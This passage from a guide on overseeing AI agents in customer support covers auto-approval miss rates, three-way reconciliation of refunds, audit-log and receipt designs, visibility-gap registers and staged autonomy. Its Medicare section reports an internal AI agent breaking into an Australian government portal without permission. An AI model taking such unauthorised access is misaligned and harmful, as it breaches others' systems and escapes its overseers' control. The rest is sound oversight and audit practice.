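The tests used different actions and took place at different times, so the rates can't be averaged. The differences between the rates fit Anthropic's account of the misses. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Ambiguous requests make that error more likely, and they are common in customer support. For example, "Sort out Maria's order" could mean a refund, a replacement or both.

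The check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic's employees. That low rate makes automatic review attractive for routine work, but the 17% miss rate led Anthropic to warn that the check can't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. In August, Anthropic still advised people to review important changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Cowork has a similar mode, "Automatically approve", but Anthropic's published figures cover only Claude Code, so they don't show how often Cowork would let through a refund on the wrong order. The mode is available by default, although an organisation's owner can turn it off. On Enterprise plans, new tasks start in "Manually approve", except in Chrome's side panel, where they start in automatic mode. On Team plans, automatic approval is becoming the default for new tasks. Members can switch modes during a session if the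 owner allows automatic approval. Cowork's default per-task approval of write tools still applies.

According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. An administrator who relied on the earlier default for a pilot would need to set it explicitly.

Supervising outcomes works when staff can find a mistake in time and reverse it, as with a wrong internal note. The gym cancellation met neither condition because Andrew learned of it only after it had become permanent. For the first stage, the retailer should turn off "Automatically approve" and have a person approve each refund and free-text reply. Meanwhile, it can run the automatic mode on fictitious cases in a test workspace, including refunds on the wrong order and replacements that take another customer's stock,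 and count how many the mode approves.

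## How an investigator reconciles an action with its result

Suppose the supervisor notices that Maria Keller's refund would return the broken lamp to stock. She changes the restock parameter to "no" and approves the new preview, and the gateway logs "refund, order 58213, completed". An investigator who reads that line a week later can't tell from it whether Maria received her $38 or whether the lamp went back into stock.

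### What "completed" can mean

The word could mean that the connector sent the request without an error, that the payment system queued it or recorded a refund, or that the bank credited Maria's card. Many systems respond as soon as they have queued a request. If the bank has closed the card, the refund fails later, and the log line doesn't change.

A request can also succeed only in part. If an older version of the connector doesn't support the stock parameter and drops it, Maria gets her money, but the lamp goes back on sale.

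*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that help run online services, distinguishes tool calls from checks on their outcome. In one example, a faulty software release slows a shop's payments. Rolling back the release removes the cause, but the service has recovered only when response times and queues return to an acceptable state. A log could correctly record "rollback completed" well before then. Of the 22 systems audited in the survey, only two could change anything, and neither had been compared with a control in live use, so this field offers little evidence on how often completed actions achieve their purpose.

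### The three-way match

An investigator reconciles an agent's action with its result by matching the approval, the call that the gateway sent, and the receiving system's own record of what changed. Accounts departments have long done something similar by comparing the purchase order, the delivery note and the invoice before paying a supplier.

Comparing only the approval and the result would reveal many errors but not their source. If a supervisor approved $45 and the payment system paid $30, the record of the call shows whether the amount changed before or after the request left the gateway.

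The third record has to come directly from the receiving system, through an account that the agent can't use. A copy of the response that the connector received would only repeat information the gateway already has.

An investigator can match the records by a shared identifier. When the supervisor approves a refund, the gateway creates a number such as A-1047 and attaches it to the call, and the connector writes it in the payment system's reference field. Software should carry the number at every step, because a model might copy it wrongly. Without an identifier, the investigator has to match refunds by order, amount and time, which fails when one order has two $10 refunds on the same afternoon. If the payment system has no reference field, the gateway can store that system's refund number beside the approval, but it won't receive the number if the connection drops before the response arrives.

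The investigator should also check that the approval came before the call and had not expired. Sure (2026) argues in *CAGE-1*, a framework for evaluating companies' agents, that a log can prove what happened without proving that a control worked. In one example, an agent may prepare a $75,000 payment but must not send the instruction until the payment has met the approval threshold. If someone approved the payment an hour after it was sent, the amounts and the recipient would still match.

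### The procedure and its outcomes

For the retailer's refunds, the investigator can work through these steps:

1. Choose a period, and wait until late records have arrived.
2. Export the approvals and calls from the gateway, and the refunds from the payment system, including any that failed.
3. Remove log entries that report the same event twice.
4. Group the records by identifier.
5. For each approval, count the completed refunds, and compare their amount, card, account and side effects with the preview.
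6. List every refund from the agent's account that has no approval.
7. Give each case an outcome, and investigate everything except the matches.

Step 6 is easy to leave out. A search that begins with the approvals will never find a refund that nobody approved.

Let *n* be the number of completed refunds that carry a given approval's identifier. The outcomes are:

| Outcome | What the records show | What to ask first |
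|---|---|---|
| Matched | *n* = 1, and every compared field agrees | Nothing |
| Missing | *n* = 0 | Did the gateway send the call? |
| Duplicated | *n* > 1 | Did any software repeat the request? |
| Altered | *n* = 1, but a field differs | Does the call contain the approved value or the final one? |
| Unexplained | A refund has no approval | Who or what else can use the account? |

Some approved actions go wrong in two ways, such as a refund that the system paid twice and in the wrong amount. The investigator should record both errors, since they may have different causes.

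### A week of refunds

From Monday 9 to Sunday 15 November, the retailer's supervisors approve 120 refunds. The payment system shows 121. Of the approvals, 117 match, one produced no refund, one produced two, and one produced a refund of the wrong amount. There is also one refund without an approval:

117 + 0 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 121

A manager who compares only the totals would look for one extra refund, but four cases need investigation. Without the unapproved refund, both totals would have been 120, and the manager would have missed the other three errors.

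Comparing the money can be just as misleading:

| Case | Approved | Paid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | $35 | $0 | −$35 |
| Duplicated | $20 | $40 | +$20 |
| Altered | $45 | $30 | −$15 |
| Unexplained | $0 | $30 | +$30 |

The differences add up to zero, so the retailer paid out exactly what its supervisors approved, though partly to the wrong people.

The gateway sent the call for the missing refund and logged "completed", but the payment system had only queued the refund. The customer's bank later rejected it because the card was closed, so a representative has to arrange another way to pay her. The retailer should also change the log's wording to "accepted" and have the connector check the final status the next day.

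The altered refund was $45 in both the approval and the call, so the change happened in the payment system. The customer had paid $30 by card and $15 with a gift voucher, and the system refunds to a card only the amount charged to it. Nobody had included that rule in the preview. Once someone adds it, the supervisor will see the $30 card refund before approving it and can decide what to do about the $15 paid by voucher.

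For the unexplained refund, the payment system's record shows the service account, but the gateway has no matching call, so the request must have gone around the gateway. The investigator learns that an employee in the payments team had used the account's key to pay a customer by hand while the gateway was down. The customer may have been owed the money, but anyone with that key can avoid every limit and approval in the gateway, so the retailer has to replace the key. If several programs had shared the account, the investigator would have had more possible sources to rule out.

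### How an idempotency key prevents a double payment

The refund was duplicated because a response was lost. At 14:02:00 the connector sent the payment system a $20 refund request, and the system paid, but the connection dropped before the response arrived. The connector was programmed to retry after a timeout, so thirty seconds later it sent the request again, and the system paid another $20. The gateway had passed on only one call, so its log looked normal.

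An idempotency key makes such a retry safe. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, and the key is a unique value that identifies one intended operation. With a key, the same events would run as follows:

1. The gateway creates one key for the approved refund, and the connector includes it in the request.
2. The payment system pays $20 and saves the key with the result.
3. The response gets lost, and the connector sends the same request with the same key.
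4. The payment system finds the key, pays nothing, and returns the saved result.

The connector can now retry as often as it needs to. This is more convenient than the one-use permit in *Agenra*, which requires a supervisor to check the payment system after every uncertain failure.

This protection works only if the retry reuses the original key, because a connector that creates a new one for each attempt will still pay twice. The payment system also has to check and reserve the key in a single step before it pays, as with the running total of refunds. It should reject a known key that arrives with a different amount. Systems may delete old keys, so a retry the following week might count as a new refund.

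A key also can't detect two approvals for the same complaint. If Dana Ortiz and a colleague each ask for a $20 refund, the gateway creates two keys and the customer receives $40. Both refunds pass the three-way match. Only the running total for the order, or a supervisor who notices the earlier refund, would prevent the second one.

### What OpenAI's logs record, and when

An organisation that uses a vendor's agent depends on that vendor for much of the second record. For workspace agents, OpenAI logs each connector call when the agent requests it and again when it completes. Its compliance logs also cover the start, completion or failure of each run, the agent's messages, its use of memory and changes to its triggers. Administrators can export the logs to other monitoring systems. A separate interface provides a trace of every run and an audit log of every change to an agent, so if the refund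 agent starts behaving differently, the investigator can check whether someone had recently edited it.

The events arrive in files that nobody can edit afterwards, each covering about ten minutes. As of April 2026, OpenAI stated that 99% of events appear in the logs within 30 minutes. The retailer's 120 refunds produce 240 events, a request and a completion for each, so two or three events may take longer. An investigator who ran the match at 12:05 a.m. on Monday could report a refund's call as missing when its log entry was only late. Waiting a day avoids most of these false alarms.

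OpenAI delivers each event at least once, so the same event can appear twice. Each event has an identifier, and the retailer can delete repeats that share one. It should not delete events just because they look alike, since two real $20 refunds on one order would also look alike. To tell a repeated log entry from a repeated payment, the retailer can check the payment system's records, where a second payment has its own refund number.

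Logs on this schedule suit a daily reconciliation. Staff can also learn from them the same morning that a connector keeps failing or that an agent is running far more often than usual. The logs can't stop an action in progress, because an event enters the log only after it has happened. If a faulty instruction made the agent refund $50 every minute from 10:00 and the first events appeared at 10:30, the agent could have paid out about $1,500 by then. The daily limit of $1,000 would have stopped it automatically at about 10:20.

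A "completed" event comes from OpenAI's side of the connection. It can record the payment system's response, but not a bank's rejection two days later. Some activity in a product may not reach the logs, which creates a visibility gap.

### Following a request with OpenTelemetry

If the retailer builds its own agent, its developers must produce these records themselves. Many would use OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for recording what happens as a request moves through several programs. Each step, such as a model call or a tool call, produces a span, which is a record with a start time, an end time and other details. All the spans from one request share a trace identifier, and each span records which one started it. For Maria's refund, a developer could see that the agent looked up her order, asked for approval, waited four minutes and then called the payment connector.

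Because the format is common, tools from different vendors can read the same trace. The project also publishes conventions for naming the model and tool calls that agents make. A tool call's parameters can contain personal data, so they may be absent from the trace unless the developers choose to record them. The retailer would need each refund's span to include at least the amount, the order number and the approval's identifier.

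Engineers designed tracing mainly to find faults, and many companies keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A 10% sample is enough to show that refunds have slowed, but it would omit about 108 of the 120 refunds. Zhao and colleagues list sampling, missing logs and clock differences among the reasons evidence about distributed services is often incomplete or misaligned. The retailer should therefore keep every trace that contains a write action.

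A trace usually ends where the retailer's software ends. If an outside company runs the payment system, the last span shows the request and response, and the investigator has to fetch the refund record separately.

### Receipts for actions

Anyone who can edit a log can alter the evidence in it. Several research proposals from 2026 would replace ordinary log lines with action receipts, which are cryptographically signed records that let others detect changes.

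*Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, requires a receipt to include the tool and its parameters, the person, service account and agent involved, the decision and the policy behind it, the approver, and the result. It also requires receipts for refused and postponed actions, which would let the retailer show that the gateway blocked a $60 refund.

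The value of a receipt depends on who signs it. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the agent signs a receipt for each tool call with a key that the model can't access. If the agent tells Maria it has refunded her and no receipt exists, the retailer can detect that the model invented the call. But the receipt covers the tool's response. If the tool returned "completed" before the refund was complete, the signature proves only that the retailer received that response.

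*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the receiving system attest the receipts. It points out that in Agent Receipts, an existing open specification, the agent's own platform signs them, so the organisation running the agent controls the signing key and could sign a false receipt. If the payment system attested the receipts, the investigator would have independent evidence for the third record, and a double payment would produce two receipts. However, the retailer can't introduce this alone, because the payment company has to adopt the scheme too.

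Signatures don't reveal a deleted receipt, so some designs also link the records in a chain. In Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya's *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), each record *R*ᵢ gets a fingerprint *h*ᵢ that also depends on the previous one:

*h*ᵢ = SHA256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *R*ᵢ)

SHA256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ means that the system joins the two pieces of data before computing the fingerprint. If someone alters or removes the fortieth record, the fingerprints of the records after it no longer match. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full control of the store could still rewrite the records and recompute the whole chain. The organisation therefore has to protect the latest fingerprint somewhere else or sign it.

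*Agent Authenticator* (2026) handles this by including the latest fingerprint in every request, which leaves a copy with each service the agent contacts. An administrator can still switch the recorder off, but doing so leaves a provable gap. The design observes every call that needs its credentials, but it learns of local actions such as file edits only from the agent's own software, so it marks those records as less reliable.

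An investigator may also need to know why the agent acted. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) links each claim an agent makes to the evidence and tool execution behind it, and lets others replay the run. If the agent justified a refund by claiming that the courier had lost a parcel, the investigator could check whether the courier's response supported that claim.

These proposals make records harder to falsify, but a signed receipt can still describe a refund to the wrong customer. The evidence for them also tends to address questions other than whether they help an investigator. VeriWeave allowed no action it should have stopped in 60,000 synthetic cases, but that test measured its decisions, not how quickly an investigator could find a wrong payment. For a first pilot, the retailer would gain more from a reliable shared identifier and a weekly match than from signing every log line.

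### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows what can happen when two organisations hold records of the same action and nobody compares them. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The breach happened on 18 June 2026 San Francisco time, which was early on 19 June in Australia.

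| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in an inbox for tips from the public | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |

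OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the further delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Meanwhile, anyone else who found the weakness could have exploited it.

Services Australia had not itself detected the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that it might never have come to light without the email. In the three-way match, this was an unexplained action on the portal, and nobody was checking for those. The agent had even created a small test file on the server.

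After receiving OpenAI's account of what happened, the agency's security team searched its own logs to confirm that the agent had done nothing more. This was the right check, because an account from the organisation that ran the agent is only one record of the event. But the team was still working through the logs on 18 September, three months after the event.

Late detection also made the search much larger. OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for incidents of this kind, using around 7,000 dedicated processors at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. The Medicare breach accounts for only part of this, since the review covers every incident and OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations.

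OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Kwon told the inquiry that it would have been better to notify the agency earlier with partial information. OpenAI has since added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet improperly, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September that an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The answer is not public. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that on 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not release its findings. Albanese said the recommendations included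 mandatory reporting by AI companies, but in the text quoted by Bot Mutiny, the recommendation is that the government "consider" it. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

The case differs from a support pilot because the agent was in internal training and evaluation and had no permission to enter the portal. The retailer's equivalent would be a refund that bypassed the gateway. A weekly match would find that refund within about a week if someone starts from the payment system's records as well as from the approvals.

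### How long to keep the records

An investigator cannot reconcile an action with its result if the logs no longer exist. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days would have deleted those from 19 June by the time OpenAI documented the breach.

Under Article 26(6) of the EU's AI Act, organisations that use high-risk AI systems (deployers) must keep the logs those systems generate automatically, to the extent that they control them. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

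This duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 changed the Act's schedule. According to the National Law Review, high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

An agent that answers customers and refunds lamps would not normally count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants probably would. The duty also covers only logs that the AI system generates, so a company could comply and still lack the payment system's records. The retailer should keep the approvals, the calls and the refund records for the same length of time, because an investigator with only two of them can't complete the match. It also has to limit who can read them, since a full set of refund records shows what each customer bought and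 complained about.

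## Finding visibility gaps and assigning their owners

Keeping every record for six months helps only if the systems created those records. A product may not log some of an agent's actions, or a preview may leave out one of their effects. These are visibility gaps, meaning actions or parts of actions that a reviewer cannot see beforehand or an investigator cannot reconstruct afterwards. By running tests, the retailer can find many of its gaps before a customer complains.

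### One harmless action for each combination

The retailer's scope permits four combinations of identity, action and destination, so the retailer needs at least four tests. Each test uses a fictitious customer, an order that an employee paid for with a company card, and a mailbox that the retailer controls. A tester runs the tests with a reviewer and an investigator, who must not know what the tester asked for.

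1. The tester saves the current state of every system that the action might affect.
2. The tester gives the agent a request, such as a $2 refund on the test order.
3. The reviewer reads only the preview and writes down every change it leads them to expect, including messages and side effects. If the action has no preview, the reviewer predicts from its entry in the approved scope.
4. The agent carries out the action.
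5. A day later, the investigator receives the date and the customer's name. From the ordinary logs, they work out who made the request, which account acted, what the agent called, what changed and where the result went.
6. The tester compares both written accounts with the actual changes and records everything that either person missed or got wrong.

The last step needs the saved state because the reviewer and the investigator can agree and both be wrong. For example, if the refund also cancelled a discount code but neither the preview nor the logs showed it, their accounts would match and both would omit the cancellation.

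OpenAI's *Trigger a Workspace Agent from the API* (2026) describes a simpler test for agents that other software starts. A developer sends one event with a unique request number to one low-risk destination, then searches that destination for the number. OpenAI also suggests tests that should not produce a new action, such as sending a request with no number, repeating a request, or sending one as a user without access to the agent. The retailer should also try one forbidden action for each combination, because a log that records successful refunds may omit refused ones.

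One test can easily miss a fault that occurs only sometimes. If a system fails to log a share *p* of actions at random, the chance that *n* tests include at least one unlogged action is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the system loses 5% of actions, a single test has a 5% chance of revealing the problem, and 20 tests have a 64% chance. The retailer would need 59 tests to reach 95%. The weekly three-way match is better at finding occasional losses because it covers every refund. The tests can also reveal effects that no log records.

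### Before, during, after and outside

A gap's position in the process determines who can notice it and what might close it.

| Position | Example | What might close it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | The preview shows the text of a reply but not its attachment | A fuller preview |
| During the action | The agent opens three other customers' orders, and staff see only its answer | A live record of each tool call |
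| After the action | The messaging service lists the channel's members today, but not those who could read last month's summary | A saved member list for each post |
| In an outside party's system | The customer's email provider puts a reply in the spam folder | A report from the provider, or a follow-up with the customer |

Visibility gaps while an agent is acting are hard to close by adding staff. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and can start secondary tasks or create other agents that operators don't always see. Tools may also run where the organisation isn't monitoring.

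Too much information can also leave a gap. The six agencies describe agent logs as large, often repetitive and loosely structured, which makes the useful events hard to extract. The tester should therefore give the investigator a time limit, perhaps two hours. If the evidence takes three days to find, the retailer can't use it to stop a run of wrong refunds.

### Cowork's audit coverage, March to November 2026

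In March 2026, organisations using Claude Cowork had a large gap in their records of what it had done. Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (2026), in a version archived on 27 March, stated that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which compliance teams use to retrieve records. Cowork was then a research preview, and Anthropic advised organisations that needed audit trails not to enable it for regulated work.

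By August, Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* had announced a beta version for Enterprise customers that returned a transcript of each session. Anthropic itself wrote that the change "closes a gap". Its support page had changed considerably by 27 November:

| Record | 27 March 2026 | 27 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance API | Did not capture Cowork | Captures Cowork sessions |
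| Audit logs and data exports | Did not capture Cowork | Coverage not stated |
| OpenTelemetry | Usage, costs and tool activity; no replacement for audit logging | Tool calls, file access and approval decisions; still no replacement for audit logging |
| History of sessions on employees' computers | Administrators could not manage or export it centrally | Enterprise administrators can retrieve it but not delete it centrally |

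According to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, OpenTelemetry events show which files Claude read or modified and whether actions were approved manually or automatically. They also include a user account identifier that matches the one in Compliance API records. The identifier shows who the user was, but an investigator may need other details to find a particular action among the tasks that person ran in a day.

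Some limits could still affect the retailer in November. If a customer asks it to erase her data, a transcript containing her address may remain on a representative's laptop, and administrators cannot delete it through the Compliance API. For organisations that have enabled settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, Anthropic describes a window of 30 days, or less if the organisation's retention period is shorter, so an investigator who starts on day 31 needs a copy that someone exported earlier.

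Anthropic no longer lists audit logs and data exports among the records that omit Cowork activity, but that doesn't prove they now include it. An administrator can check by running one Cowork task in the cloud and another on a laptop, putting a different unusual phrase in each and noting the start times, then searching every type of record for both sessions. A log that omits message text may still show the session under the user's name and start time.

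### The missing run identifier

OpenAI's workspace agents had a different gap when other software started them. According to OpenAI, in June 2026 the trigger returned "202 Accepted" with no response body or run identifier. This standard web response means the server has accepted the request but may not have finished the work.

Suppose the retailer's help-desk software starts the weekly summary at 9:00 on Friday and receives this response. By 10:00, nothing has appeared in the support channel. The help desk can't tell whether the run is still in the queue, has failed, or is waiting for someone to approve the post, which is a write action and so needs approval by default.

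Administrators could look for the run in OpenAI's compliance logs, but the run and the help desk's request had no shared identifier, so someone still had to match them. If two requests arrived within the same minute, their timestamps might not show which run belonged to which request.

OpenAI has since narrowed the gap. In late November, OpenAI's *Trigger workspace agent runs* described a response that includes a link to the ChatGPT conversation. Developers who opt into a beta feature, which OpenAI had added by 12 August, also receive a run identifier. Their software can use it to check whether the run is queued, in progress, suspended, completed or failed. In the Friday example, "suspended" would mean that the agent was waiting for an external action or tool, so staff could look for an unanswered approval request.

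The API still doesn't return the agent's answer, and "completed" means only that the run finished, so the retailer also has to check the channel for the post. OpenAI's June guide recommends telling the agent to start each post with the request number. This makes the check easier, but the model may copy the number wrongly.

The trigger also accepts an idempotency key, so a repeated request doesn't queue a second run. The key wouldn't stop an agent from posting the summary twice within one run.

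Both products changed within months, so each entry in a list of gaps needs a date. A March policy that listed Cowork as absent from the Compliance API would have been wrong by August, as would a June policy that listed the run identifier as unavailable. The retailer should recheck each entry when the vendor updates the product and at each scope renewal.

### A gap register

Suppose the retailer runs its tests on Monday 16 November, before renewing the scope that expires on 27 November. The order lookup passes. The other tests and the previous week's reconciliation reveal four gaps, which the retailer records in a register:

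| Affected combination | What is unseen | Consequence | Owner | Temporary restriction | Closing test | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service account; refund up to $50; original card | Before: how much of the order the customer paid by voucher | A supervisor approves more than the card will receive | Priya Nair, payments manager | Representatives handle orders paid partly by voucher | A reviewer correctly predicts the card refund on a test order paid partly by voucher | 20 Nov |
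| Service account; refund up to $50; original card | Outside: a bank's later rejection | The customer remains unpaid while the log shows an accepted refund | Priya Nair | At most 20 refunds a day, with staff checking the final status of each | A simulated rejection reaches the retailer's records and alerts the payments team | 27 Nov |
| Representative's account; send a reply; customer's verified address | After: whether the agent or the representative sent it | Nobody can establish who promised compensation | Tom Becker, head of IT | The agent drafts, and the representative sends | An investigator picks out the agent's five replies from ten | 27 Nov |
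| Service account; post a weekly summary; internal support channel | During: whether a run is waiting or has failed | Staff miss a week of complaints | Helen Cho, head of customer support | An employee starts the summary in ChatGPT and watches it finish | With an approval left unanswered, the help desk shows the run as suspended | 20 Nov |

The temporary restriction starts on the day someone finds the gap, because otherwise the agent could keep acting unseen until the due date. The restriction can be narrow, so that the agent continues to handle most refunds while representatives take the few orders that involve vouchers.

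A test for closing a visibility gap needs a clear pass or fail result, such as whether an investigator can pick out five specified replies from a set of ten. "Improve email logging" is too vague to test because it could describe almost any change. The investigator shouldn't be the person who built the fix, because that person already knows where to look.

### What an owner must be able to do

ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical case in which several agents share the work of approving payments or updating records, and each makes only part of the decision. When the result is wrong, scattered logs and opaque reasoning make it hard to find the cause or the person responsible. The agencies recommend unified logs of interactions between agents, policies that define who owns the risk, and a clear assignment of responsibility for errors. They don't specify what powers such an owner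 should have.

The owner of a visibility gap needs the power to restrict the agent's scope. If Priya Nair needs the pilot sponsor's agreement to suspend refunds, the sponsor effectively owns the gap, and the register should name the sponsor. The owner also keeps the restriction in force, arranges the fix, gets someone else to run the closing test, and reopens the entry if an update brings the gap back.

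She also needs a deputy with the same access, so that refund problems don't wait until she returns from holiday. The retailer can check that the deputy can step in by asking them, without warning, to suspend refunds in a test copy of the system and timing how long it takes.

Gaps tend to stay open when nothing happens on the due date. The retailer can make permission lapse by adding these dates to the approved scope. Let *E* be the scope's end date, and *g*₁ to *g*ₙ the due dates of the open gaps that affect one combination. That combination then expires on:

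min(*E*, *g*₁, …, *g*ₙ)

The refund combination has gaps due on 20 and 27 November, so the gateway blocks all agent refunds after 20 November unless the voucher gap has passed its test. If refunds are blocked, representatives would issue them themselves. If the voucher gap closes in time, the expiry date moves to 27 November.

A strict deadline can interrupt a useful service over a minor gap, so the retailer may want to allow one extension. Someone senior to the owner should approve it in writing, with a reason and a new date, and the temporary restriction should stay in place during the extension. An open gap also blocks any expansion of the combination it affects.

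### Responsibility inside the company and at its vendors

Singapore's framework spreads responsibility across an organisation. IMDA suggests that senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, while product teams design, test and monitor them. Cybersecurity teams set security requirements and try to break the system, and users follow the usage policies and report problems.

In IMDA's case study of PwC Singapore, which uses agents to draft sections of internal reports, a "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use and human oversight. A risk team advises on controls, the developers monitor the system, and specialists review each draft. The retailer could divide the work on a visibility gap in the same way. IMDA accepts that a department can be accountable for an agent's identity, but a gap, like the approved scope, needs one named person who is accountable for closing it.

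Sometimes only a vendor can close a gap. For example, no customer could have added Cowork to Anthropic's Compliance API. The gap's owner should still be an employee of the customer, since the vendor doesn't decide which tasks the customer gives the agent. IMDA likewise holds that organisations deploying agents remain accountable for what the agents do. As far as the contract requires, the vendor provides the promised records, documents what they leave out and fixes faults.

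IMDA advises organisations to settle these obligations in the contract and to ask vendors for features such as logs of tool calls and access history. If a vendor doesn't offer them, an organisation can choose another product, build its own or limit the agent's use, for instance by keeping it away from sensitive data.

Some organisations have narrowed their use of agents in this way. In February 2026, Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* (2026) directed people to Claude's chat and Claude Code as alternatives to Cowork, noting that the university's audit systems covered both. According to IMDA, the pharmaceutical company MSD by default confines agents built into vendors' products to those products, because it is concerned that vendors may not have thoroughly tested actions across platforms.

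When a gap can only be closed by a vendor's fix, the retailer can't set the release date, so the due date should be the day the owner decides whether to keep the restriction, replace the product or give up the action. When the vendor announces a fix, the owner should still run the closing test, because the new feature may be in beta or unavailable on the retailer's plan.

### Scapegoats and empty names

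Naming an owner can make it easier to blame the wrong person. Suppose the retailer's directors choose a payment provider that doesn't report bank rejections, and 30 customers go unpaid. The register lists Priya Nair as the gap's owner, so the directors may discipline her for a weakness they accepted when they signed the contract. An owner who expects this has a reason to leave gaps out of the register.

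A gap can also have an owner in name only. A project manager who needs every cell in the register filled before a launch may enter whoever is least likely to object. If that person owns 15 gaps and each takes three hours a week, they have 45 hours of extra work a week on top of their ordinary job.

The retailer should hold owners responsible only for what they control. It can expect Priya to impose the restriction, arrange the test and report a missed deadline, but not to prevent every rejected refund. If she asks to suspend refunds and a director refuses, the register should record her request, the refusal and the director's name. The director is then responsible for the decision to continue. After an incident, the retailer can use Causal Analysis using System Theory, which the six agencies recommend for finding causes in the whole system. The investigation would then cover the choice of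 payment provider.

Automatic expiry also limits the damage from an owner in name only, because the permission ends even if the owner does nothing. It doesn't help with a gap that nobody reported, though. A director can also still pressure staff to mark a failed test as passed, which would be harder if an investigator from outside the pilot reran some of the closing tests.

The case for named owners rests on reasoning and common management practice. The six-agency guidance cites no measurement of whether assigning an owner closes gaps sooner or prevents harm, and the PwC case study describes roles without comparing results before and after. The retailer can collect some evidence by recording when someone found each gap, when the restriction began and when the closing test passed. If restrictions routinely begin a week after discovery, the gap owners probably lack the authority or the time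 to act.

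## Deciding when to expand the scope

Once an owner closes a visibility gap, the agent can resume the work it already had permission to do. Letting it issue larger refunds, serve more users or work with less supervision is a separate decision, and several proposals set out stages for expanding an agent's scope.

### Published ladders of stages

The ladder from Mohsenzadegan and colleagues begins with an observe stage, in which a gateway logs the agent's actions without blocking any. In shadow mode, the gateway also records what it would have decided, and reviewers check where those decisions differ from current practice. Selective enforcement then applies the rules to well-understood actions, and broad enforcement applies them to more actions. Each stage expands the gateway's control without giving the agent new permissions. The gateway can't stop a bad refund in the first two stages, so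 the retailer should use them only while employees still make the payments.

Other staged approaches expand what the agent may do. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with the consulting firm Capgemini, gives each deployment a written authorisation profile that records its scope, authority, controls and owners. The deployment moves to the next phase only after it meets minimum requirements the organisation set beforehand.

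| Ladder | Stages | What moves a deployment up | Basis for the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohsenzadegan and colleagues | Observe; shadow; selective enforcement; broad enforcement | The team understands the differing decisions, the review load and how to handle incidents | Tests of the decision software on constructed cases, but none of the ladder |
| Sure | 0: sandbox only; 1: retrieves and summarises; 2: prepares actions for approval; 3: executes limited actions; 4: executes approved workflows under continuous monitoring | A formal evaluation before high-risk use at levels 3 and 4 | Illustrative cases and a proposed validation |
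| Cuneo and colleagues | 0: assist; 1: recommend; 2: act with approval; 3: bounded autonomous; 4: high-authority autonomous | A new decision, backed by tests of the changed actions or authority | Existing standards and research, with a fictional bank as the example |
| World Economic Forum | Design and assess; prepare and deploy; monitor and improve | Minimum requirements at each phase gate | Workshops and interviews |

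Sure also scores individual controls from 0 to 4, so "level 3" can mean either an agent that acts alone within limits or a control that software enforces.

A more serious problem is that the risk can grow while the level stays the same. If the retailer raises its refund limit from $50 to $200 and a supervisor still approves each payment, the agent remains at level 2 on both numbered ladders, although one wrong refund could now cost four times as much. Cuneo and colleagues use their levels only as a summary of the binding document, an operating envelope that sets out the permitted actions, accounts, limits, approvals and duration, much like the retailer's approved scope.

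Zhao and colleagues instead rank evidence by where the agent was tested, from fixed datasets up through replays of past incidents, sandboxes and shadow mode to a small, reversible trial in production. They argue that claims about an agent should not go beyond the highest setting in which it was tested. If the agent handles every refund correctly in a test copy of the payment system, the retailer still has no evidence about its results with real customers.

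### Capability and permission

An agent's capability is what it can do, while its permission is what the organisation allows it to do. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues describe how ExxonMobil, where they work, rates each system's capability and permission separately. The capability rating sets the highest level of autonomy that makes sense. Reviewers then lower the permitted level until the risk is acceptable.

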